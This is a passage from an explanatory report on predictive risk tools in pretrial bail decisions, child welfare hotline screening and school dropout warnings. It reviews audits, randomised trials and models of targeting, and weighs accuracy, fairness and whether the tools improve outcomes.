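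### Scores that help to produce what they predict

If detention causes later crime, a high score that leads to detention can help cause the crime it predicts. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, imagine an 18-year-old with no record who goes to prison because of a high score. Another prisoner extorts money from him, he joins a gang for protection, and after his release he kills a man for the gang. Anyone who later tested the tool against the records would count his case as a correct prediction.

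They also show how a trait with no bearing on crime can come to predict it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women all have a 20 per cent chance of offending later if released and a 30 per cent chance if detained. Judges wrongly believe that men are more dangerous, and detain 500 men but only 100 women. Later, 250 of the men and 210 of the women offend. A developer who trains a model on these records will find that men are riskier, but only because the judges' mistaken belief led them to detain more men. The finding will hold up in new data for as long as judges keep doing so.

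The PSA does not use gender, but it can produce the same effect in another way. A 30-year-old with no record has 0 points on the scale for new arrests, and so a score of 1. If detention leads to a guilty plea and a jail sentence, the next assessment adds 1 point for the conviction and usually 2 for the sentence. Those 3 points raise the score to 3, which is high enough for a New Jersey police officer to seek a warrant. The first detention has made a second more likely, even if the defendant's behaviour has not changed. This sequence is realistic, since MDRC found that guilty pleas fell when Mecklenburg County released more people.

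Khosrowi and van Basshuysen do not conclude that courts should give up the tools, since a judge's private hunch can come true in the same way and can't be audited. They want developers to establish how a tool affects the behaviour it predicts, and to base its predictions only on causes of crime that don't depend on those predictions. This is difficult because it requires knowing what each person would have done if they had not been detained. Ordinary court records don't contain that information, so checking a tool's accuracy against them is not enough.

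### Zombie predictions and text messages

Past data can also make defendants look riskier to release than they now are. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), John Logan Koepke and David Robinson coined the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts based on conditions that a reform has since changed. Many defendants miss court because they forget the date, can't get time off work or have no transport. If a county starts to solve those problems, a model trained on earlier data will overstate the risk of release, and the county may keep detaining people for a risk it has already reduced.

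Reminders are the best-tested example, and they have randomised trials behind them:

- In Nebraska, researchers sent postcards to misdemeanour defendants in a trial of nearly 8,000 people. Without a postcard, 12.6 per cent missed court. With one that also mentioned the penalties, 8.3 per cent did.
- In New York City, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) found that text messages cut missed appearances for low-level offences by 21 per cent. A clearer summons form, which they tested separately and without randomising, cut them by 13 per cent.
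- In Santa Clara County, California, a trial with more than 5,000 public defender clients found that text messages cut the share who received a warrant for missing court from 12.1 to 9.7 per cent. The share who went to jail for it fell from 6.2 to 4.8 per cent.

The effects were modest in absolute terms, and most people in the trials faced minor charges. Reminders won't stop someone who intends to flee. But they reduced missed court dates, which the Dane County scores did not, and they didn't require predicting who would forget.

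If reminders cut missed court dates by a fifth in every group, a group that used to miss 30 per cent of its dates would now miss 24 per cent, but the PSA would give its members the same scores as before. In principle, a county can correct for this by testing the tool on recent cases and changing its recommendations. The inputs are harder to correct, because a court date that someone missed years ago, before the county sent reminders, permanently adds a point to their score.

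### The withdrawal of 2020 and what followed

The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American advocacy group, had promoted risk assessment for years as the alternative to money bail, but withdrew its support in February 2020. It said the tools could no longer be part of a fair pretrial system because they draw on data shaped by structural racism. More than a hundred civil rights and community organisations had taken a similar position in 2018. In November 2020 Californians voted down Proposition 25, which would have replaced money bail with risk assessment.

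In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, the psychologists Sarah Desmarais and John Monahan and the criminologist James Austin defended the tools with research. They argued that the instruments predict reasonably well across racial groups, and that courts can use them to release more people without increasing crime. They also argued that a judge without a score still reads the same arrest record, shaped by the same unequal policing, and may go back to money bail.

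The trials support neither the fear that scores would worsen racial disparities nor the hope that they would reduce them. In Dane County the scores did not change racial disparities. In Mecklenburg County the PSA rated Black defendants high risk more often than other defendants, yet MDRC found that it had no effect on disparities. These findings don't answer the Institute's moral objection to using such data as a reason for detention, which applies whatever the overall results.

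The PSA has outlasted the dispute, and Imai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that dozens of American jurisdictions still give it to judges. New Mexico's courts commissioned a statewide test of its accuracy, which Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg completed in December 2025 (*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*). In Pennington County, South Dakota, researchers at Policy Research used 4,570 cases to examine how well the scores predicted missed court dates and new arrests.

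Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that Dane County would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The county did not receive the final report on its own trial of the PSA until four years later. In its *2024 Year in Review*, the county's Community Justice Council reported that the tool had "failed to achieve hoped-for improvements". A page on the council's website nevertheless associates the PSA, in combination with other changes, with higher rates of release and less use of money bail. Judging by the county's own trial, the PSA did not meet Wang and colleagues' minimum standard of delivering what its promoters promised, although it did no measurable harm.

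## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool: which child welfare reports to investigate

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores families after someone calls a hotline to report that a child may be in danger. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, use the score to help decide whether to send an investigator to the home. Courts, by contrast, apply COMPAS and the PSA to people the police have already arrested.

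An investigation can bring a family help, but it can also be frightening and end with a child in foster care. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that agencies investigate the families of about 37 per cent of American children before adulthood. Dismissing a report can also leave a child in danger. The paper found that in California, most children whose maltreatment an agency confirmed for the first time had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

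### From a hotline call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate most reports of neglect and other risks of harm, and staff use the tool only for those. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A caseworker takes the call, looks up the family in county records, recommends whether to investigate, and then runs the tool. A supervisor sees the report and the tool's score and makes the decision.

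The inputs come from a data warehouse in which the county links records from many public agencies. These records cover earlier child welfare reports, jail, juvenile probation, treatment for mental illness and addiction, and public benefits. The county launched the first version in August 2016 with two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county dismissed the call. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Later versions predict only removal from home.

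The tool converts each child's estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers about a twentieth of the children in the developers' test data, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5 per cent. Fewer than half of the children with that score enter foster care. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Gerchick and co-authors published by the American Civil Liberties Union, describes how the scores affect screening. If anyone in the household scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, staff must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule. If everyone scores 12 or less and all the children are at least 7, the tool recommends dismissing the call.

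### Predicting the agency's own decisions

The county wants to know whether a child will come to serious harm, but much of that harm is never recorded, so the developers used removal from home as the target variable instead. The county's human services department describes the target as safety problems so significant that a judge will order the child's removal (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The judge is independent of the department, but only sees a case because the department's staff have investigated it and asked for removal. The target therefore depends both on how much danger the child is in and on what the department does about it.

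Suppose investigators visit 1,000 children in a poor district and 1,000 in a wealthy one, and 100 in each group are in serious danger. They remove 80 of those 100 from their homes in the poor district but only 40 in the wealthy one, perhaps because wealthy parents can hire lawyers or pay for treatment. A model trained on these records will predict a risk of 8 per cent in the poor district and 4 per cent in the wealthy one. It will pass a calibration test, because its predictions match the removal rates. More data of the same kind would not reveal that the danger was equal.

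Arrest records have a similar fault, but the police who make arrests are separate from the court that uses a COMPAS score. In Allegheny County, one agency helps produce the outcomes, trains a model on them and acts on the predictions. The score also influences later outcomes, since a high score makes an investigation more likely and children seldom enter foster care without one. The ACLU audit asks how anyone could then tell when the tool has made an error. The county has known of the objection since at least 2019, when Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* included "Doesn't the AFST just predict child welfare system decision-making?"

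Removal is more than a record of the agency's habits, contrary to the strongest form of this objection. The best evidence comes from a Colorado county that used a similar tool, also trained to predict removal. Grimon and Mills compared the tool's scores with hospital records that its developers had never seen. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds that doctors associate with maltreatment. The pattern also held within racial and income groups, although this does not show that the same score means the same danger in each group.

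The county's public description still blurs the difference between the outcome the tool predicts and the harm that outcome stands in for. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as estimating "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years".

### Who appears in the records

A parent who gets counselling through a public programme appears in the county's data, while a parent who pays a private therapist probably does not. Seeking public help can therefore raise a score, because the model can't distinguish a family without problems from one that dealt with them privately. The ACLU audit found people in the data whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of using public behavioural health services. Those with the record scored up to 3 points higher.

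A call screener told Cheng and colleagues that a poor family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance. The county replies that, for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. Both could be right, because the county compares families whose other records are alike but, as one supervisor pointed out, poor families also tend to have more records of other kinds.

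Some inputs record whether a person has ever been in a particular system, however long ago. The audit counted how many reported households these inputs affected between 2010 and 2014.

| Someone in the household has ever been | Households with a Black member | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| In juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

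The benefits records cover so many of the reported families that they are little use for telling families apart. The jail record separates families more, but it counts even if the charge never led to a conviction, and a parent can't do anything to remove it.

### The audit of the design

The developers also had to decide how to combine the scores of several children, and they chose to use the highest. The ACLU audit gives a hypothetical example of a call about a five-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings score 10 and 18. Staff must treat the whole family as high risk because of the eldest child's score, although the call was about the youngest. About 15 per cent of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that a household with three children included at least one such child would be $1 - 0.85^3$, or about 39 per cent. The true figure is lower because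 siblings' scores are usually close together, but using the highest score still pushes families' scores up.

Combining children's scores into a household score raises the scores more for Black families. Under the county's rules, 33 per cent of Black households in the audit's data would have counted as high risk, against 20 per cent of other households, and household size did not explain the difference. The county has a reason to combine scores, since an investigator visits a home and not a single child. But the developers mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children. When the auditors measured accuracy for households, which is how staff use the tool, the results were sometimes worse and the racial gaps wider.

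The auditors then retrained the model without some of its most disputed inputs. Leaving out juvenile probation lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Leaving out probation, behavioural health and all the "ever in" records together lowered it by less than 0.01. The county could therefore have dropped these inputs with almost no loss of accuracy, so keeping them was a policy choice that nobody put to a public vote. This part of the complaint also seems easy to fix without giving up the tool. The audit covered the version in use in 2021, and the county has since introduced another.

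### What call screeners did with wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, often because the database returned a zero where there should have been a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, examining 11,802 reports from the tool's first 17 months to find out whether staff noticed the errors.

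Staff often compensated for the errors. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated about 30 per cent of cases if the score was right, but almost 60 per cent if it should have been higher. They were worse at catching scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and still investigated 57 per cent of those it had flagged by mistake. Staff would have investigated some of those families anyway, since they investigated about 45 per cent of cases overall.

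De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well partly because they could look up the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Screeners who have always worked with a score may be less able to spot a wrong one.

### Overrides and racial disparity

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions between 2016 and 2018 with a hypothetical automatic policy of investigating every case that scored 15 or more. They initially found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under the policy, but was 9 under staff decisions. After the county sent them corrected data, *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations.

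| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The study supports keeping people in charge of the decision. It gives less support to the idea that the tool made decisions fairer, because the racial gap was nearly the same before the county adopted it. The simulated policy would also have investigated many more children of both races, which explains part of the difference between its gap and the staff's. In the original data, however, staff decisions produced a smaller gap than the score alone at every cut-off the researchers tried.

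The researchers also watched and interviewed 13 staff members. Several said the score gave too much weight to a family's past and too little to the current call. One described a family that the county had just investigated and cleared. An anonymous caller then repeated the allegation, and the tool produced another high score. In another case, a child scored 20 but was already in custody, so there was no reason to investigate the home. Some staff also discounted reports they thought reflected a caller's prejudice.

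It is unclear whether the overrides made decisions more accurate. The first analysis found the score alone 4.5 points more accurate than staff, but the corrected data showed staff 2 points more accurate than the score. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion. In both analyses, whether a decision counted as correct also depended partly on whether the child was later removed from home, which staff were not trying to predict.

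Elsewhere, staff appear to have paid even less attention to such scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, reports on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match a score. They did not object to the tool in principle.

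### The Colorado trial

None of these studies could establish whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in the Colorado county, covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal. The tool made no recommendation, and no score obliged the teams to investigate. They consulted the tool in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

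Grimon and Mills measured the results in hospital records from the whole state, which are much stronger evidence than a count of removals. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 7 per cent of the time. An index combining injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a difference that would occur just under 5 per cent of the time on the same assumption. The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5 to about 0.6 per cent.

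The researchers had registered the six signs before the trial, but not the index or the test of extreme values. Visits in which a doctor recorded maltreatment were too rare to show an effect either way. The trial is also part of a research programme led by two of the people who built Allegheny's tool. Even so, all six signs moved in the right direction, and the index result held under many alternative calculations.

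Teams with the score investigated about 30 per cent of reports, as before, and surprisingly did not investigate high-scoring children more often. But they chose better: investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without the score. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the current allegation. Teams may also have considered which children an investigation would help, and so moved towards targeting by effect. The trial can't rule out that a plain reminder to consider the family's history would have worked just as well.

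The findings on disparity are favourable but weaker. Without the score, teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and with it the gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Gaps in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50 to 80 per cent, although chance could explain this. Grimon and Mills reported the reduction as highly significant in an earlier draft because of a software error, which they have corrected.

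They also simulated a policy of investigating the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this policy did not clearly protect children better than the teams that saw scores, and it would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving a score to people who deliberate, but it does not support letting the score decide.

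A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had different results. It covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to choose cases for closer scrutiny. Seeing the score led to more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. There was no sign that racial gaps widened. The fall in reports could mean that fewer children were harmed, but it could also arise because children who have been removed from home are no longer there for neighbours to report.

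### Withdrawal and expansion

Oregon dropped a similar tool in 2022, about a month after Cheng and colleagues published their study. Grimon and Mills cite this decision as an example of states holding back from using these tools because of concern about bias. Grimon and Mills had not yet published their results, so Oregon had little evidence on whether such tools protected children. Los Angeles County and Illinois had earlier abandoned privately built tools that made many errors and whose workings they could not inspect. Los Angeles County later began working with the developers of Allegheny's tool.

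Allegheny County has kept its tool, which its web page still described as part of call screening at the end of October 2026. The county has also advised other places that are considering similar tools. Federal officials have been encouraging about such tools too. FREOPP, an American think tank, cites a 2026 issue brief from the Administration for Children and Families on the "opportunities" that predictive modelling offers child welfare agencies.

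### Whether benefit is enough

The Colorado result seriously challenges the view that tools of this type always fail to achieve their own aims. If the effect is real, removing the score would lead to more injured children. The agency can't visit every family, so it has to choose which ones to visit, and the teams chose worse without the score. The children also can't protect themselves, which gives the state a stronger reason to act on a forecast than it has when sentencing an adult for crimes not yet committed.

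That defence applies to the tool as Colorado used it. Allegheny's rules make investigation the default above a certain score, so a supervisor needs a reason not to investigate. No trial has tested whether that rule prevents injuries. An independent ethics review nevertheless found Allegheny's tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. Accuracy there largely meant predicting removals, so the review's argument also depends on better predictions making children safer, which only a trial like Colorado's could show.

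Even if the tool were proven to benefit children on average across thousands of cases, a parent could still object that they don't know why an official is at the door or how to correct a mistake. Lazar's requirement that the public be able to check how officials use power over them is hard to meet in either place. In Colorado, an agreement between the county and the tool's designers keeps secret which of the several hundred possible inputs the model uses. The trial's results can't justify that secrecy, because nothing in them suggests that the benefit depended on it, so the county could publish the list and keep using the tool.

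Full disclosure would not resolve the whole complaint, because part of it concerns the agency's authority to enter the home at all. *Child Welfare's Legitimacy Crisis* (Laris, 2026) introduces the scholar Jill Duerr Berrick's argument that current conflicts over child welfare reflect a crisis of legitimacy, caused partly by lost trust. A parent who does not accept that the agency removes the right children has little reason to accept a score that predicts which ones it will remove. Hospital records are more persuasive evidence for such a parent because the agency does not write them.

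## Wisconsin's dropout warning system: accurate predictions without better outcomes

Wisconsin used predictions to decide which students to help first. A mistaken score could mean a student missed out on some extra attention, but it could not put anyone in jail or foster care, so objections to coercion are weak here. The remaining objection is that accurate predictions may not improve outcomes, and the state's records allow an unusually large test of this.

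About 6,000 students drop out of Wisconsin's public schools each year, most of them in eleventh or twelfth grade, according to the state Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. The department launched its warning system in 2012 to identify students likely to drop out while they were still in middle school.

### What the schools received

The system gave each student a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of graduating within four years of entering high school, so a low score meant a high risk. It used more than 40 facts, including attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test scores, race, gender, family income and details of the student's school. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a student was high risk if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5,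 and low risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5. Everyone else was moderate risk. Each year the system labelled about 11 per cent of students high risk and 6 per cent moderate risk.

Staff had to log on to a state website to see the scores, and about two thirds of districts did so at least once a year. The department called the score a starting point for inquiry and recommended beginning with the high-risk students. But Liu and colleagues note that the department never prescribed how to act on a score and did not systematically record what schools did.

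### How well the scores ranked students

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined about 215,000 students whom the system had scored in eighth grade and whose graduation outcomes they could check. Nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk students and just under 70 per cent of the high-risk students. The AUC was 0.80, at the top of the usual range for deployed models.

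This counts against the view that social outcomes are too hard to predict. But more than two thirds of the students labeled high risk graduated on time, so the label was much better for deciding which students to look at first than for predicting what would happen to a particular child.

The scores were also badly calibrated. They understated every student's chance of graduating, and by more for white students. Among students with an actual 80 per cent chance, white students scored around 35 and non-white students around 60. A school working up from the lowest score would therefore have reached white students before non-white students with the same chance of graduating. The department had particularly wanted to help students from disadvantaged groups. In 2020, 94 per cent of the state's white students graduated on time, compared with 75 per cent of its Black students. Perdomo and colleagues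 don't know whether the error widened that gap, and they point to existing methods that could correct the error.

### Just above and just below the line

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label helped students by comparing those just below the threshold with those just above it. A student whose score plus margin came to 78.4 was labelled high risk, while one at 78.6 was labelled moderate risk. Such students are otherwise much alike, so if the label led to useful help, those just below the threshold should have graduated more often than those just above it, despite their slightly worse predictions.

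The comparison covered 1,888 students within one point of the high-risk line, in districts whose staff had logged on. Students labelled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 points less likely to 11.6 points more likely. When the researchers doubled the width of the band around the line, the estimate fell to 2.4 points. For the line between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The data are compatible with no effect and with an effect of five points. Five points would be impressive, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

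They also tested whether adding the predictions to a model that already had all the other facts improved its forecasts of graduation, as it should if the predictions had changed what happened to students. Adding them raised the AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863, although this test works only if the predictions varied more or less randomly from year to year.

Neither result proves that the system was useless. A counsellor who read the scores and ignored the labels would have treated students at 78.4 and 78.6 alike, and the comparison would miss any help that both received. It also doesn't show what happened to students with much lower scores. The state ran the system for about a decade without anyone showing that it raised graduation rates. A record of which students received which help would have made the system's effect much easier to determine.

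### Schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether individual scores would be the best way to direct the help if it did work. They trained two new models on the same students. One used only facts about the school and district, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local income, and the other also used facts about each student. They tested both on about 40,000 students who were not in the training data.

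| The 11 per cent at highest predicted risk | School and district facts only | Student facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 68% | 61% |
| Attendance rate | 91% | 88% |
| Average test scores, in standard deviations below the mean | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Male | 52.5% | 63% |

Facts about individual students improved the prediction, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the improvement makes no difference to the number of graduates. If help raises any student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, then helping 1,000 students produces 50 more graduates whether or not the model uses those facts to choose them. The extra accuracy would matter only if the model without those facts often picked students who were almost certain to graduate anyway, but it rarely did.

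Their argument depends on help raising every student's chance of graduating by the same number of points. If help instead cut each student's risk of not graduating by an eighth, helping 1,000 students from the individually chosen group would produce about 49 more graduates, compared with 40 from helping 1,000 students chosen by the school-based model. Perdomo and colleagues think the school-based group could also benefit more, because its students are closer to graduating and may respond better. Which of these is true in Wisconsin is unknown, because nobody has measured how the effect of help varies with risk.

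The school-based model works because Wisconsin is so segregated. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. More than two thirds of the students at those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90 per cent qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that a school-based model would also work in a place like New York City.

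The finding weakens Wisconsin's case for singling out individual students, because a department that can find nearly the same level of need from public facts about schools needs some other reason to collect disciplinary records and label children. Parents can also understand and dispute a decision to fund schools with low graduation rates more easily than a probability attached to their child. Perdomo told the technology news outlet The Markup (2023) that the school-based approach was also "much more actionable", and it allows remedies, such as smaller classes, that a school can't give to one student. Everyone in a district gets the same score, so the approach would be a poor way to judge a particular student, but giving a school more money doesn't require judging individual students.

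The school-based model misses struggling students in good schools. It did not flag about 10 per cent of the students in the test, even though the individual model put their chance of graduating below 90 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues reply that such schools have fewer students at risk, and so more staff time for each.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, about six months after the study first appeared. In its letter to districts, the department called this a pause to explore tools that would better meet schools' needs, and did not mention the study.

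### Programmes that reported gains

Warning systems have done better elsewhere, though mostly on outcomes short of graduation. In 2014 the US Department of Education began a randomised trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, and assigned roughly half the schools to adopt the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System. After a year, fewer students in those schools were chronically absent. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) also reports a reduction in course failure. According to Perdomo and colleagues, the programme had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low average grades, and a two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Raji and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Rossman and co-authors that found significant improvements in graduation at some sites.

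The programme in the 73-school trial differed from Wisconsin's in what happened after a warning. The *High School EWIMS Implementation Guide* (2024), from AIR, a research organisation that supports the programme, describes a cycle in which staff identify students who are off track, match each one with a form of help, and monitor whether the help is working. The programme also uses different warning signs. AIR's *EWIMS Implementation Guide* (2020) tells schools to flag students for attendance, behaviour or grades, which can change, and not for family income or having a single parent. Wisconsin's website showed separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, moves and test results, but the overall score combined them with background facts.

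The choice of warning signs affects what staff can do with a list of flagged students. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which examines a commercial warning system at a college, describes an adviser with forty flagged students to see in a month. One is on the list largely because of her postal code, her source of funding and being the first in her family to go to college. The adviser can't change any of these. An international student is not flagged, because international students have usually completed their courses in the past.

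The trials are only weak evidence for predictive optimisation. They compared schools that had the whole programme with schools that had none of it, so the gains may have come from the extra meetings and support. A school could also flag absences and failing grades with a rule written by hand. The Wisconsin study could have missed a small improvement in attendance because it measured graduation, whereas the trials measured attendance after a year.

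### Whom to remind about student aid

Schools that start with the students at highest risk assume that those students will gain at least as much as others. An experiment at the City University of New York shows that this assumption can be wrong. American students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year, and in 2017 the university sent extra texts and emails about this to a randomly chosen half of 25,167 community college students. The messages raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from about 37 to 43 per cent. In a second round in 2018, they raised it from 38 to 50 per cent.

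*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the university could have reminded only half of the students.

| Who gets the reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| Half, chosen at random | Half |
| The half with the largest estimated effects | 68% |
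| The half chosen by a simple model built on predictions | About 75% |
| Everyone | All |

Reminding the students with the worst predictions would have raised the application rate from 36.5 per cent to only about 38.5 per cent, less than reminding students chosen at random. Reminding those whose chances of applying were estimated to rise most would have raised it to 41.2 per cent. Reminders had the least effect on the students least likely to apply, some of whom had already left college.

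The simple model that did best assumes that a reminder pushes every student equally hard:

$$P(\text{applies}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bT)}}$$

Here $a$ is the student's own inclination to apply, $T$ is 1 for students who get a reminder and 0 for the rest, and $b$ is the strength of the reminder. The same reminder has the largest effect on undecided students. If it raises one student's chance of applying from 50 to 57 per cent, it raises another's from 10 to only about 13 per cent, and a third's from 90 to about 92 per cent. The model therefore gives priority to students in the middle of this range.

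Prediction was more useful here than the first row of the table suggests. Even with 25,000 people, estimates of how each student would respond to a reminder were noisy. Athey and colleagues did better by first predicting who would apply without a reminder, which is easier, and then using the experiment to learn how that prediction related to the reminder's effect. Even reminding the students *most* likely to apply worked well. But without the experiment, the university could not have known whether to remind students with high or low predicted chances of applying.

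A text message also offers little help. Sitting down with students to fill in the form might do most for those least likely to apply, so the result doesn't show that Wisconsin's counsellors were wrong to start with the students at highest risk, only that somebody needed to check whether they were right.

### More places or a better model

An agency with money to spend can improve its predictions or help more people. Perdomo (2024) compared these options mathematically by dividing the benefit of a small increase in capacity by the benefit of a small increase in accuracy. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) applies the same ratio to agencies that want to find the people in greatest need.

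In their model, an agency wants to find the worst-off share $\beta$ of a population and can screen a share $\alpha$. Accuracy is $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. If outcomes and errors follow bell curves, the agency finds this fraction of the worst-off:

$$V = \frac{\Phi_2\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),\ \Phi^{-1}(\beta);\ \rho\right)}{\beta}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{R^2}$$

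The numerator is the chance that a person is both among the worst-off and among those with the lowest predictions.

Suppose that an employment office has 1,000 jobseekers and wants to find the 200 who will fare worst. It can interview 200 people, and its model has an $R^2$ of 0.25. The formula gives these results:

| Option | Interviews | $R^2$ | Worst-off people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 200 | 0 | 40 |
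| Use the present model | 200 | 0.25 | 87 |
| Improve the model | 200 | 0.35 | 98 |
| Interview more people | 300 | 0.25 | 115 |

The extra interviews find 28 more people and the better model finds 11 more, a ratio of about 2.5. The office should pay for the interviews unless they cost more than about 2.5 times as much as improving the model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, for small changes, the ratio is at least 1 whenever $R^2$ is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the agency can screen no more people than it wants to find. Most current systems explain about 20 per cent of the variation, which is within that range. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed the same pattern, even though they do not follow the assumed bell curves.

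The best argument for prediction is in the same table. The present model helps the office find more than twice as many people as it would by choosing at random, which would take about 436 interviews to do as well. Going from no model to a mediocre one helps a great deal, and so does perfecting a nearly perfect model, if the office can interview exactly as many people as it wants to find. In Wisconsin, easily obtained facts about schools may already provide most of the gain from having a mediocre model, which would explain why the facts about students added so little.

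The choice between more interviews and a better model depends largely on their costs, because there is no natural way to equate 100 interviews with a tenth of a point of $R^2$. An agency may pay for a better model mostly once, but it must pay interviewers every year. This comparison also assumes that an unnecessary interview is harmless. That is reasonable for job advice, but in a bail court or a child welfare agency, more capacity would mean detaining or investigating more people.

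### Choosing people or places

Ali Shirali and co-authors studied more generally when an agency should choose individuals and when it should help everyone in the worst-off units, such as districts or schools. If information were free and perfect, choosing individuals could never do worse than choosing units. But information costs money that could have paid for help. Suppose an agency can afford 100 grants and 90 per cent of people in the poorest district need one. Giving out all the grants there wastes about ten. If assessing individuals would cost more than ten grants, the agency does better without assessments.

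Shirali and co-authors found that choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as districts, only when inequality between units is low and the budget is large. When inequality is low, where people live reveals little about their needs, and an agency with a large budget soon runs out of districts where almost everyone needs help. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) extended the model in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* and found that choosing units also works better when data are expensive, when people are badly off on average, and when individual need is hard to predict. Wisconsin's high inequality favours choosing units, although its outcomes are fairly easy to predict.

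Jacobsen and Kohli also considered privacy. Receiving a grant for poor people reveals that someone is poor, which can expose them to shame or worse. Jacobsen and Kohli designed ways of choosing individuals that limit what the results reveal to others, and found that the loss of efficiency becomes negligible in large populations. The degree of privacy made little difference to whether it was better to choose individuals or whole districts. So an agency can't reject individual targeting just because the list of recipients might leak information. Their methods don't address the objection that a state should not collect so many facts about each child.

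### Waiting and ranking

Predictions improve as a student gets older, but the time left to act on them gets shorter. *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) describes the same problem within a single college term. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, show that waiting can even make an agency worse at ranking people by risk, even though it knows more about each of them. The people at highest risk are the easiest to identify and also the first to drop out, and those who remain are more alike. When inequality is high or the budget is large, acting early on rougher predictions tends to do more good than waiting. This supports Wisconsin's decision to start in middle school, and Perdomo and colleagues think data about schools would let the state start when children first enrol.

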